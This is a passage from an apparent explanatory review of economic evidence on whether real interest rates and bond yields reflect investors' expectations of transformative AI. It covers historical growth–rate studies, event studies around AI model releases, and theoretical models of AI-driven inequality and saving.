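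I would put less weight on this seven-century record than its length suggests. To isolate the long-run trend, Rogoff and colleagues keep only fluctuations that last more than a hundred years, and seven centuries contain few of those. Any two series that drift in opposite directions for that long will have a negative correlation, whatever the cause. Chow and colleagues suspect that default became less likely over time, which would lower yields without any change in the safe rate. They note that measured real rates jumped during the Napoleonic wars, when lenders had reason to worry about repayment. But Rogoff and colleagues also find a long decline in rates on private mortgages, so the falling risk of lending to kings can't be the whole explanation.

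### Why the results conflict

The studies use different interest rates. Hamilton and his co-authors, like Lunsford and West, use short-term rates, which central banks set or strongly influence. When a central bank raises its rate to fight inflation, growth slows, so high real rates go with low growth for a while even if the Ramsey rule is correct. Averaging over ten years removes some of this effect, but not necessarily all of it. But Rogoff and colleagues use long-term rates and also find a negative correlation, so the difference in maturity can't explain the whole disagreement.

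Measuring expected inflation is another problem. Before governments sold inflation-linked bonds, economists had to estimate it, and most did so from past inflation. Chow and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an example from September 2023. US inflation over the previous year was 3.7%, and a simple statistical model would have predicted about the same for the next year, but professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Using the model would have made the real rate look a percentage point too low, which is a large error when the whole effect under study may be half a point.

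The errors were probably far larger during the world wars. US inflation rose from 1% in 1914 to 20% in 1917, and Lunsford and West's real rate fell far below zero. Between 1914 and 1945, ten-year average growth and the real rate moved in opposite directions almost every year. Governments were running war economies, and lenders accepted poor returns for reasons largely unrelated to their future consumption.

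The choice of period seems to matter most. Lunsford and West use short-term rates throughout. They set expected inflation to zero until 1914 and estimate it from past inflation after that, but estimating it for the earlier years as well hardly changed their results. They find no relationship between GDP growth and real rates over the full period, but a positive one when they leave out the years before 1950. The relationship with productivity growth is negative even after 1950, the opposite of what is expected, and they leave the explanation to later research.

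### Gold, fixed exchange rates and inflation targets

The link between growth and real interest rates has varied between periods partly because monetary systems have changed. Under the gold standard, which most large economies had adopted by the late nineteenth century, a country promised to exchange its money for a fixed amount of gold, and its interest rates had to be consistent with that promise. Under the Bretton Woods system, from the end of the Second World War until the early 1970s, governments fixed their exchange rates to the dollar, and many restricted foreign lending and held down domestic interest rates. Savers there might expect rapid growth but be unable to demand a higher return. Since the 1990s most rich countries have had inflation targets, which give central banks a reason to raise rates when faster growth threatens to push up prices.

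In *Why So Low for So Long?* (2017), Claudio Borio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements tested whether growth and other usual causes of saving and investment explain real interest rates, using data for 19 countries since 1870. They found some of the relations that theory predicts in roughly the last 30 years of the data, but these did not hold over the full period. Lasting shifts in real rates coincided instead with changes in the monetary regime.

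In their much longer series, Rogoff and colleagues find clear breaks in real rates in 1349, after the Black Death, and in 1557, when several governments defaulted. They find little support for breaks in 1914 or 1981, two dates that economists often connect with changes in monetary policy, which is a reason for caution about how much such changes affect real rates. But a change of regime may look small next to a trend that lasts for centuries and still move real rates for decades, which is the horizon that matters when interpreting the yield on a thirty-year bond.

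*Bond-Stock Comovements* (Campbell, Pflueger and Viceira, 2026) shows that the prices of government bonds and shares tended to rise and fall together in the late twentieth century but have tended to move in opposite directions since. It finds a similar switch for inflation-linked bonds. If good news about growth raises both share prices and bond yields, bond prices should fall when shares rise, as they have for most of this century. The earlier pattern suggests that something other than growth news was dominant then.

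People's memory of inflation may be one cause of high real interest rates. *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences* describes a model in which people who have lived through high inflation continue to expect it, and the central bank keeps real short-term rates high in response. Investors in the model don't foresee the eventual fall in rates, so long-term real yields rise about as much as short-term ones. Real yields can then stay high for years, as they did in the 1980s, without anyone expecting unusual growth.

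Almost all of Chow and colleagues' data on inflation-linked bonds come from the era of inflation targeting. Their estimate of the link between growth and real interest rates may well be correct for that era, but it is a reasonable guide to an AI boom only if central banks keep behaving in roughly the same way.

### Ageing, saving and safe assets

Real rates in rich countries fell for about three decades before the pandemic, and slower growth was only one cause. Rachel and Smith, in *Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, think they can explain about 400 basis points of a 450-basis-point fall. They attribute some of it to slower growth, mainly in the later years, but more to changes in how much people wanted to save and invest. Populations aged, inequality rose and emerging economies saved more, which increased the supply of savings. Companies needed less money to invest because equipment became cheaper,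 and governments invested less.

Lunsford and West's correlations are consistent with the claim about ageing. People aged 40 to 64 save a lot for retirement, and US real rates were lower when they made up more of the population. Of their 33 correlations for demographic variables, 29 have the theoretically expected sign, and about half of those are statistically significant.

Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r\*?*, combines these causes in a single model of the rich countries. In the model, the natural rate falls from 5% in 1970 to roughly zero in the long run, while household wealth grows from three times annual GDP to more than six. Slower growth and ageing are important causes. So is a growing preference for safe assets, because when investors want a larger reward for risk, the safe rate falls by nearly the same amount. The model leaves out rising inequality, which other economists think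 may have lowered the natural rate by another percentage point.

Rachel's model isn't independent evidence that growth raises interest rates, because he builds that link into it. It is useful for showing how large the other influences could be. If ageing, longer retirement and demand for safety can together move the natural rate by several percentage points over fifty years, a simple comparison of growth and yields over the same period will wrongly attribute some of their effect to growth.

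Rachel estimates that, without any new forces, the natural rate would be about 0.6% in 2025, within a range of 0% to 1.2%, and would then decline slightly further. Federal Reserve estimates published by Haver Analytics average roughly 1.2% across eleven advanced economies, the highest since before the financial crisis and at the top of Rachel's range. Long-term real yields are higher still. Rachel thinks perhaps half of their recent rise corrects an earlier fall that was larger than the fall in the natural rate. An AI boom is one possible reason for the rest. His AI scenario is a strong but ordinary boom, with growth far below 30%, and it raises the natural rate by about one percentage point over several years.

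Obstfeld, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, says that ageing and demand for safe assets may still be holding rates down, and that it is an open question whether AI, government deficits and other new forces will outweigh them. Real yields could therefore stay flat while investors grow more optimistic about AI, if other forces offset the effect.

### The boom of the late 1990s

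The late 1990s are the best modern test, because investors knew about a new technology and US GDP grew by more than 4% a year from 1997 to 2000. People who expect AI to raise rates often cite this period. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* notes that estimates of the neutral rate rose along with productivity growth in those years, but PIMCO thinks the wider evidence for such a link is thin.

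Real yields rose between 1997 and 2000. The Treasury sold its first ten-year TIPS in January 1997 with a coupon of 3.375%, and those sold in January 2000 had a coupon of 4.25%. The Treasury sets the coupon just below the yield that buyers accept, so the ten-year real yield rose by nearly a percentage point in three years, to well above today's 2.95%. Some of that yield compensated buyers for holding a new kind of bond that was hard to sell, and the Federal Reserve was raising short-term rates by the end of the period.

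The real yield of 4.25% in January 2000 was a poor forecast of growth. Over the next ten years, the US economy grew by a little under 2% a year. Chow and colleagues' pooled data imply growth of 2.6% after a real yield of 1.6%, and 0.7% after a yield of −0.2%. They warn against taking these predictions seriously, and the 2000 yield is an example of why. Extending a straight line through the two points to 4.25% gives a forecast of about 5.4% growth, roughly three times the actual rate.

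Real yields did not show how long the productivity boom would last. Productivity kept growing quickly until about 2004, but the ten-year real yield had dropped to around 2% by 2003. Lunsford and West find that trend productivity growth rose from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s while the real rate fell. Chortareas infers the natural rate from US market participants' forecasts and also finds a marked decline since the late 1990s.

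A widely recognized technology boom coincided with a rise of about one percentage point in real yields, and investors were badly wrong about the decade that followed. A similar rise today would probably be weak evidence about growth in the 2030s.

### Fear of death and saving

The historical evidence on extinction risk is indirect. Economists have mostly found that people save less when they expect to die sooner. Besides the studies of AIDS treatment and Huntington's disease, Chow and colleagues describe an experiment in Malawi in which researchers gave accurate information to people who underestimated how long they would live. Those people then invested more in crops and livestock. In the US, people who expect to die younger save less, even after researchers adjust for income, cognitive ability and attitudes to risk.

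Evidence about whole populations is scarcer. When deaths in childbirth fell sharply in Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, each extra year of life expectancy was associated with a 3% increase in years of education. This supports the general idea that people invest more when they expect to live longer, but it is evidence about education, not financial saving.

The closest parallel to AI risk is the fear of nuclear war. Across 19 rich countries in the 1980s, national saving tended to be lower where more people thought a nuclear war was likely. Chow and colleagues' 2023 paper also reports US evidence, including a 1990 survey of 431 people, but describes it as showing that greater fear went with more saving. This appears to be a mistake, because the title of Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod's 1993 study of that survey, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, indicates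 the opposite, which agrees with the theory.

Even so, a country's politics, age structure or some other factor could affect both fear and saving. The effect of nuclear war on saving could also differ from that of extinction, because a nuclear war would leave survivors.

### From 6% growth to 30%

Growth in the modern data mostly lies between about 0% and 6% a year. The Industrial Revolution is the obvious precedent for a larger change, but it provides little support for the theory that faster growth raises real rates. Rogoff and colleagues count 1732 to 1810 among four periods of unusually low real rates. However, growth was still slow by modern standards, and bond markets could not have reacted to later growth that hardly anyone at the time could have foreseen.

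Suppose the modern estimates do apply, and investors become certain that growth will rise from 2% to 30%. Real rates would then rise by about 15 percentage points using the average estimate of 0.53, and by more than five using the lowest, 0.19. In this extreme case, the sign of the relation therefore matters much more than its exact size, and the long-run studies dispute the sign.

The historical estimates are misleading in a different way when 30% growth is only a possibility. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of explosive growth from year ten raised expected average growth over thirty years from 2% to about 5.7%. Multiplying that increase by 0.53 gives a rise of about two points in the thirty-year real yield. But even if explosive growth made the bond worthless, a 20% chance of it could add at most 0.74 points to the yield. An economist who relied on the historical average would look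 for a rise nearly three times too large and, if it didn't appear, might wrongly conclude that investors saw no chance of explosive growth.

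## How bond yields have moved when new AI models were released

Event studies of new AI models test how investors react to news about AI more directly than decades of data on growth and yields can. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around model releases. This is surprising because, under the Ramsey rule, good news about growth should push yields up.

### Dates and windows

An event study works only if unrelated news averages out across the chosen dates. The July 2026 version of the study uses 30 dates, from the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to the launch of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. The releases are major updates to the main models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These companies most often had a model near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by which answers people prefer.

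The study uses two windows, one covering the 15 trading days (about three weeks) before and after a release, and the other covering 30 trading days before and after. Studies of central-bank announcements often use windows of less than an hour, but a new AI model is rarely a complete surprise on the day, so a window that short would miss any reaction to what investors had already learned. For example, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did, and the British and American AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release.

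But long windows include more unrelated news. Suppose a yield typically moves six basis points a day for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Over the 30 days of the shorter window, those movements would typically add up to a net change of about 33 basis points, up or down. Averaging over 30 separate events would reduce that noise to about six basis points. For the longer window it would be about 8.5, so a real effect of ten basis points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

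The events aren't separate, either. Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, when the average trading day fell inside almost four of the longer windows. Andrews and Farboodi therefore use a regression in which

change in yield on a given day = sum of the effects of all nearby releases + everything else.

The regression assumes that a release's effect on yields on a given day depends only on how many days away the release is. For example, 6 August 2025 came one day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and one day before OpenAI released GPT-5. In the shorter window, the regression treats that day's change in yields as the sum of a "one day after" effect and a "one day before" effect. Adding up the daily effects across the window gives the total change around a typical release. This method separates overlapping releases properly only if all releases affect yields in the same way, which is unlikely.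 The authors call it an imperfect solution.

### Ruling out chance

In the simple averages, bond yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and the fall lasted at least six weeks after a release. The regression also shows falls, mostly at longer maturities, starting about 10 to 15 trading days before the release.

Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test to check whether luck could explain this. They reran the regression 5,000 times, each time replacing the real release dates with the same number of randomly chosen trading days in each year. The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least as extreme as the real one if releases had no effect and their timing within each year was random.

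Release dates may not be random, though, because a company may rush out a model when a rival releases one. The second test therefore keeps the real dates and shifts the yield data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. It allows for any pattern in the release dates, but assumes that yield changes behaved in much the same way throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after each release, so the authors dropped every release after 7 July 2025, which left 22 dates.

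Testing many maturities of two kinds of bond will probably turn up one that looks unusual by chance. The paper corrects for this by comparing the most extreme change among all the bonds with the most extreme change in each set of random dates. The corrected permutation p-value is 0.039 for the 15-day windows and 0.132 for the 30-day windows, so only the first meets the usual 5% standard. Because there are two windows, the paper suggests doubling the smaller value, which gives an overall p-value of 0.078. The evidence from all 30 releases together is therefore suggestive but not strong.

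### Faster and slower progress

Andrews and Farboodi separate releases that impressed people from those that disappointed them by using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. More than 1,900 people have forecast when a single AI system will pass a demanding set of tests, which include a Turing test, general robotic skills and knowledge exams. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases, which Andrews and Farboodi call "faster", and later around the time of 13, which they call "slower".

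| Corrected p-value | All releases | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation test, 15 days | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| Permutation test, 30 days | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.744 |
| Time-shift test, 15 days | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| Time-shift test, 30 days | 0.150 | 0.120 | 1.000 |

Yields fell significantly only around faster releases. For these releases, doubling the smaller p-value gives 0.014 with the permutation test and 0.06 with the time-shift test, which is much stronger evidence than the pooled result.

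A significant fall in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't prove that the groups differ. A more direct test compares two rankings of the releases, one by how far the forecast moved and the other by how far yields moved. In the 15-day windows, the rankings have a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, so yields tended to fall most when the forecast date moved earlier. The corrected p-value across all the bonds is 0.003. In the 30-day windows, the correlation drops to 0.22 and the corrected p-value rises to 0.441, so the result depends heavily on the choice of window.

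If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields didn't rise around slower releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around slower releases and 1.3 around faster ones. This explanation is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. Nearly all of it comes from releases in 2022 and 2023, because the probability was already above 95% by autumn 2023 and could hardly rise further.

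### What the falls would mean for beliefs

The authors translate the falls into beliefs with a version of the Ramsey rule. They look at real interest rates on lending that starts ten years from now, by which time AI should be affecting growth. In their model,

change in this forward rate = change in the annual chance of an extreme outcome + γ × change in expected growth − ½ × γ² × years × change in the variance of growth,

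where "years" is the length of the loan. An extreme outcome is either human extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, and the model can't tell the two apart.

In the study, the forward rate fell by roughly 0.098 percentage points around the average release, compared with other dates, whatever the length of the loan. Greater uncertainty would have lowered the rate more for longer loans. If lower growth expectations explain the whole fall and γ is 2, the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 points. If growth expectations didn't change, it lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points.

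Around releases, ordinary Treasuries with maturities of about nine years or longer became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones (TIPS), which suggests that investors lowered their long-run inflation forecasts. A lower chance of an extreme outcome can't be the only reason yields fell, because it would have raised the prices of both kinds of bond in the same proportion.

An effect of 0.049 points per release adds up to 1.47 points over 30 releases. Investors who expected 2% growth in 2022 would have expected about 0.5% by the end of 2025. The other version is no easier to believe, because the annual chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 points in total and so must have started at least that high. That starting level implies a 45% chance of extinction or limitless abundance between ten and thirty years ahead. This belief alone would have added about two points to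 the thirty-year real yield, which was only 1.6% at the end of 2022.

Part of the problem is that the belief estimates come from simple averages over the longer windows, which overlap, so a fall in yields on 14 November 2025 counts towards four different releases. Andrews and Farboodi also think the model is too simple, and they cite the size of these estimates as a reason to look for other explanations.

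### Leaks, a bank failure and tariffs

OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Frightened investors usually buy Treasuries, which lowers yields regardless of AI news. Andrews and Farboodi therefore repeated the analysis leaving out each date in turn, then each possible pair and trio. Yields still fell around faster releases. Leaving out any single date changed the result little, but leaving out some pairs and trios removed its statistical significance.

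The 2025 versions of the study covered releases only up to the end of 2024, partly to avoid the US tariff announcements and other policy changes that followed. More than half the dates in the new version are from 2025. To check whether this affects the results, the new version analyses late 2022 and 2023 together, then 2024 and 2025 separately. Yields fell around faster releases in all three periods, though each has too few events for a precise estimate. Around slower releases, yields fell in some periods and rose in others.

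They also controlled for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news. Separately, they drew their random dates only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, economic announcements or Treasury auctions. In both checks, the falls in yields around faster releases remained significant at long maturities, so they are unlikely to have occurred only because companies tend to release models near these events.

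Leaks are harder to assess. Andrews and Farboodi correctly argue that the study will understate the effect if investors learn about a model before the window opens. But yields start to fall two or three weeks before a release, and METR got access to GPT-4.5 only one week before its release. Investors may have heard rumours earlier, or something else may have been lowering yields.

A shorter window leaves less room for other news to affect yields. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a 2026 post, Kung, Lustig and Paron report that the ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points over three days around 17 releases and by 9.0 over fifteen days, which would mean that most of the fall came close to the release. They attribute the falls to better government finances but give no significance test. In the September 2025 version of their study, Andrews and Farboodi found that with windows of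 five days on each side of a release, the fall in Treasury yields was only marginally significant at 20 and 30 years and insignificant at shorter maturities.

That version also found that yield movements around releases were of ordinary size but happened to go mostly the same way. The authors had expected unusually large movements, in either direction, because investors should be learning more than usual. For the thirty-year Treasury, the p-value for the size of the movements was 0.764. If investors had learned something important about the future of the economy from the releases, yields should have moved more than they do in an ordinary month.

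Compiling the list of releases also involves some judgement. The September 2025 version dates xAI's Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024, and the 2026 version dates it to 15 May. For OpenAI's first reasoning model, the earlier version uses the full release of o1 in December 2024, and the later one uses the preview in September. These differences are large for a study whose windows extend three to six weeks on each side of a release. Yields fell with either list, which is somewhat reassuring.

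### Shares, company bonds and default insurance

If AI releases move Treasury yields, they should move other prices too. Corporate bond yields behaved much like Treasury yields, falling around faster releases and changing little around slower ones. The credit spread, which is the extra yield companies pay over the government, widened significantly around slower releases and narrowed slightly, but not significantly, around faster ones.

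Andrews and Farboodi also looked at credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. The cost of insuring against a US government default over five years showed no clear pattern around releases, which is some evidence against the idea that AI news makes government debt look safer. But changes in the risk of AI-related companies could hide such an effect in credit spreads. Treasury trading volume didn't change noticeably.

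Share prices hardly reacted to the releases. The S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, which makes chips for several of the AI companies, mostly moved as they did around random dates. This is puzzling, since a release that changes investors' view of the whole economy should also matter to the leading supplier of AI chips. However, Nvidia's shares are very volatile, which could hide a reaction, and a release can be good for one of its customers and bad for another.

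Comparing shares with one another is a more sensitive test. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the shares most sensitive to AI beat the least sensitive ones around the time of 29 releases of leading models. The gap was roughly two to four times as large as it was for 36 other releases. Investors therefore seem to learn something about AI from major releases, though what they learn has no obvious connection with the return on a thirty-year bond.

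### From pessimism to an open question

Andrews and Farboodi's main finding in *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) has held through a year of revisions, but they have become less sure what it means. In the first version, they concluded that investors had lowered their growth expectations, their estimate of existential risk, or both, and added that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth.

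| Version | Release dates | Fall in forward rate per release | Fall in expected growth if γ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 15 | 0.132 points | 0.066 points |
| September 2025 | 15 | 0.208 points | 0.104 points |
| July 2026 | 30 | 0.098 points | 0.049 points |

The July 2025 figure came from the wrong sample and was corrected in September. The 2026 estimate isn't fully comparable with the earlier ones because it is based on inflation-linked bonds and a longer horizon. Still, the implied change in beliefs has roughly halved since September 2025.

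Andrews told MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* that he had thought growth expectations might rise, and found the fall in yields "very, very surprising". Farboodi suggested that investors might fear job losses and greater inequality, but said the study had no direct evidence of this. (The article says that bond prices fell, but they rose.)

In their September 2025 abstract, Andrews and Farboodi still interpreted the falls as a sign of lower expected growth or a lower chance of extreme outcomes. In the 2026 abstract, they give no direction and say only that investors may take transformative AI seriously. Besides safer government debt, they now discuss other reasons yields could fall while investors become more optimistic about growth, such as most of the gains going to people who save a lot. They say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

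Even the weaker conclusion is slightly too strong, because yields would also respond to AI if investors expected only modest changes in growth, saving or tax revenue.

### Open-weight models

Almost all the models in these studies are closed, meaning that the company keeps the model on its own computers. Companies such as Meta, Mistral and Alibaba have released open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeats the analysis with both kinds. It covers 24 closed and 23 open models released between November 2022 and August 2025, and uses windows of 15 trading days before and after each release.

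He finds that yields fall around closed releases and rise around open ones. By the end of the window, the thirty-year Treasury yield was 17.6 basis points lower after a closed release and 12.8 higher after an open one. The fall is clearly significant (p = 0.01) and the rise only marginally so (p = 0.06), but in his tests the difference between them, about 30 basis points, is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference is only 15 to 18 basis points for thirty-year inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS), so part of it comes from expected inflation.

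When he combines all the releases, the average change is close to zero. This would remove the implausible totals, because investors' beliefs would have moved back and forth instead of steadily towards lower growth.

Open models are also usually less capable than closed ones, and more of them are Chinese. Björkegren split the releases by capability and by distance from the best model of the day, and the open ones by country of origin, but none of these explained the pattern. The direction of the Metaculus forecast, which is central to Andrews and Farboodi's result, did not explain it either. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models are open, to their own sample, yields still fell around faster releases, but the result was less significant.

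The rise in yields around open releases is the weaker of Björkegren's two results. It becomes hard to distinguish from the general trend when he uses medians, shorter windows or controls for other news. His confidence intervals are also slightly too narrow. When he checked them against random dates, the 95% intervals contained the right answer only 91% to 92% of the time.

An even greater difficulty is that some models were released close together. OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. Their windows share 29 of 31 trading days, so the regression attributes both a rise and a fall in yields to almost the same period. Other releases were also close together, such as OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, which came out a day apart in December 2024. In addition, the thirty-year yield had fallen by 13.4 of the eventual 17.6 basis points by the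 end of the release day, so for the releases to explain the fall, investors would have had to learn most of the news before the public did.

Investors may well think that open models spread the benefits of AI more widely, or lead more companies to borrow and invest. Björkegren mentions explanations like these but doesn't claim to have shown any of them. Open and closed models use very similar technology, so yields could also have moved in opposite directions for reasons unrelated to the releases.

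### Tests that reach into 2026

Both studies end in 2025. A test by the investment firm PIMCO covers 43 release days starting in January 2023. It probably includes some 2026 releases, since Advisor Perspectives (2026) carried PIMCO's article on 6 July 2026. The test tracks the real interest rate that markets imply for the five years starting five years after each date. That rate rose by about 100 basis points over the whole period. It fell by a total of about 100 basis points on the release days and rose by about 200 on all other days combined.

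Counting single days avoids the problem of overlapping windows, but PIMCO doesn't report how likely its result would be by chance. If the rate typically moves by six basis points a day, the changes on 43 random days would typically add up to about 39 basis points in either direction. A fall of 100 would then be unusual, but the total depends on which releases PIMCO counted as significant, and it doesn't list the dates.

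A proper test of the 2026 releases will take longer. The time-shift method needs more than nine months of data after each release, so even the January releases have only recently become eligible. Yields have also moved for other reasons, and the large rise in the ten-year Treasury yield between late February and early October would easily hide a fall of ten basis points around a single release.

Two recent market scares about AI give mixed evidence on bond yields, and neither can substitute for a test of how yields move when models are released. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, linked a nine-basis-point fall in the ten-year yield on 15 October to worries about AI. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found that an AI sell-off in early November had almost no effect on long-term yields.

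## Why expected AI growth could lower safe interest rates

Yields may fall after a new model release because investors expect the economy to grow faster but their own position in it to worsen. If everyone shared equally in AI growth, the fall would instead mean that investors had become gloomier about growth. Several economists have built models in which AI makes the economy much richer while safe interest rates fall. The results depend largely on who buys the bonds and what they expect to live on.

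### Two households and one bond

Suppose a worker and an owner together consume 100 units this year. Both know that AI will double total consumption in ten years but cut the worker's consumption by a quarter, because it will do much of the worker's job. With impatience at 1% and γ at 1, the Ramsey rule gives each a different interest rate at which they would neither lend nor borrow.

| | Consumption now | In ten years | Annual growth | Real rate from the Ramsey rule |
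|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 60 | 45 | −2.9% | −1.9% |
| Owner | 40 | 155 | 13.5% | 14.5% |
| Both together | 100 | 200 | 6.9% | 7.9% |

An economist who looked only at total consumption would expect a real rate of 7.9%. If only the worker trades bonds, the rate is −1.9%, because the worker will accept a small loss to have something extra when times are bad.

Inequality produces the low rate only if something stops the owner from borrowing against future AI profits. At −1.9%, the owner would want to borrow and spend some of that future wealth today. If the two could lend to each other freely, the worker would consume about 42 units now and 84 in ten years, the owner would consume 58 and 116, and the rate would be 7.9%. In practice, such borrowing is difficult because lenders don't know which companies will win, and some of the eventual owners may still be at school.

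This also weakens the reply that rich investors dominate asset prices. An investor who expects to be rich can push yields up by selling bonds or borrowing. Once that investor has sold all their bonds and can't borrow more, the remaining buyers set the price.

### A race to save or a race to invest

Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, includes such a barrier in a 2026 model. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares, rises from 6% to over 20%.

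In the model, AI automates most human labour, which moves income from wages to the owners of capital. People who live on their wages expect to lose out, and they can't buy risky assets that would give them a share of the gains. They therefore "increase their savings in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", according to a passage quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. The extra savings go into safe assets, so the safe rate falls.

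With impatience at 1% and γ at 1, the simple Ramsey rule would put the real rate at 12% when growth is 11%. Maresca's model puts it about twelve points lower, near zero, although companies in the model still have to offer shareholders returns of more than 20%. Bond yields fall at every maturity, but only slightly, even if AI spreads very quickly. A nearly unchanged long bond yield would therefore be weak evidence about whether investors expect transformative AI.

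A year earlier, Maresca had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% if there is no race for wealth. AI again replaces human workers, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year. But here the households divide up the AI labour according to how much capital each owns when AI arrives:

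household's share of AI labour ∝ (its capital ÷ average capital)^λ.

The parameter λ (lambda) measures how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount, and the model reduces to the original argument of Chow and his co-authors without the extinction risk. If λ is 1, as in the main results, a household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more AI labour than average. If λ is 4, it gets about 46% more.

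Every household therefore has a reason to save more before AI arrives. The total amount of AI labour is fixed, so when everyone saves more, nobody gets a larger share and everyone has consumed less. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. The extra saving funds more machines, which lowers the return on each one. People still want the machines because owning them also gives a claim on AI labour, which bonds don't, so bonds have to pay much more interest to attract buyers.

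This last detail matters because bonds and capital would have to pay the same return if they counted equally when households divided up the AI labour. Extra saving would then push that return down. The 2025 model in effect explains why people might abandon bonds for AI capital.

The sign changes mainly because the models differ in who can buy capital. Everyone can in the 2025 model, so fear of being left behind makes people want to own AI, whereas wage earners can't in the 2026 model, so the same fear makes them want safe bonds. Theory settles little here, and Maresca fairly writes that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

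Real workers are somewhere in between. Many own shares through pension funds, but often not enough to replace a salary. Few buy thirty-year Treasuries themselves, so the low-rate result also depends on banks, insurers and pension funds passing workers' demand for safety on to the bond market.

### When the rich save more

Low rates don't require poor and frightened bond buyers. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, gets them from the saving of the rich. Workers in this model own nothing and spend their wages. Capitalists own everything, and they value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy, so they save a larger part of their income as they get richer. The interest rate is

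real rate = impatience + growth of capitalists' consumption − θ × capitalists' consumption,

where θ (theta) measures how much capitalists value wealth itself. Growth still raises the rate, exactly as in the Ramsey rule with γ at 1, but being rich lowers it. Once the economy stops growing and settles down, the formula becomes

real rate = impatience ÷ (1 + θ × wealth).

For example, suppose impatience is 4% and the real rate starts at 3%. If capitalists' wealth then quadruples, the rate falls to about 1.7%. If θ is zero, the rate returns to 4% however rich they become, so the whole effect depends on this assumption about what capitalists want.

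AI makes a large rise in wealth possible because it is capital that does workers' tasks. Normally each extra machine adds less output than the last, because there are too few workers to use it. AI also adds labour, so the return on capital doesn't fall over a wide range of capital levels. Caballero finds that the economy can then settle in either of two states, one with little capital and a higher interest rate, or one with a lot of capital and a lower rate. Wages are higher in the second state, even though workers get a smaller share of total income.

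The economy moves from the first state to the second only when investors are irrationally optimistic for a time. They overestimate the return on AI, share prices rise and companies build more. Capitalists consume less to pay for the building, expecting to consume much more later, and this pushes interest rates up during the boom.

Investors' optimism fades as results disappoint, but it fades more slowly over time because each new year of evidence adds less to what they already know. If the optimism takes five years to halve, it takes another ten to halve again. If the economy builds enough AI capital to pass a threshold before the optimism fades too far, it continues to the high-capital state even without optimism, and interest rates end up lower than they began. Otherwise, the economy falls back to where it started.

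Caballero's May and July 2026 drafts both end with low interest rates, but they describe the boom differently. In May, he described the optimism as rational but fragile, with rates staying high at first and falling sharply later. In July, he described it as a mistake, with rates rising before they fall.

Long-term yields could fall even as short-term rates rise. If investors foresaw eight years at 4% followed by 22 years at 1.7%, the thirty-year yield would be about 2.3%, well below the original 3%. Caballero interprets the falls in long yields around AI releases as a response to news that a richer, low-rate economy has become more likely. That is possible, but the model is a theoretical illustration, and Caballero doesn't fit it to data. Neither of its two states has lasting growth, so it describes a one-off increase in the size of the economy and can't show what growth of 30% a year would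 do to interest rates.

The prediction that a shift of income from labour to capital lowers interest rates also depends on the rich being the ones who save. In the textbook overlapping-generations model, young workers save out of their wages and spend the money when they are old, so the same shift reduces saving and raises rates. In the simplest version, with thirty-year generations and capital that wears out within one generation, an increase in capital's share of income from a third to a half raises the annual real rate by about 2.3 percentage points.

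### Insurance against a disaster that people survive

Even people who expect to gain from AI may want some insurance in case they don't. The precautionary term in the Ramsey rule is tiny in normal times, but it grows quickly when people are unsure about growth over many years. Ordinary ups and downs partly cancel out over three decades, while a mistake about the average growth rate compounds. With γ at 1, an extra percentage point of expected growth has no effect on the thirty-year real yield if investors' uncertainty about average growth over those thirty years also rises from zero to about 2.6 points. With γ at 2, about 1.8 points is enough. (These figures use a bell-shaped distribution, so they include some chance of a very bad three decades.)

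Uncertainty could therefore hide quite a large boom. AI spending itself gives investors a reason to be unsure. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were roughly double that. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) point out that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match this spending. A boom that depends on such large bets could raise both expected growth and uncertainty.

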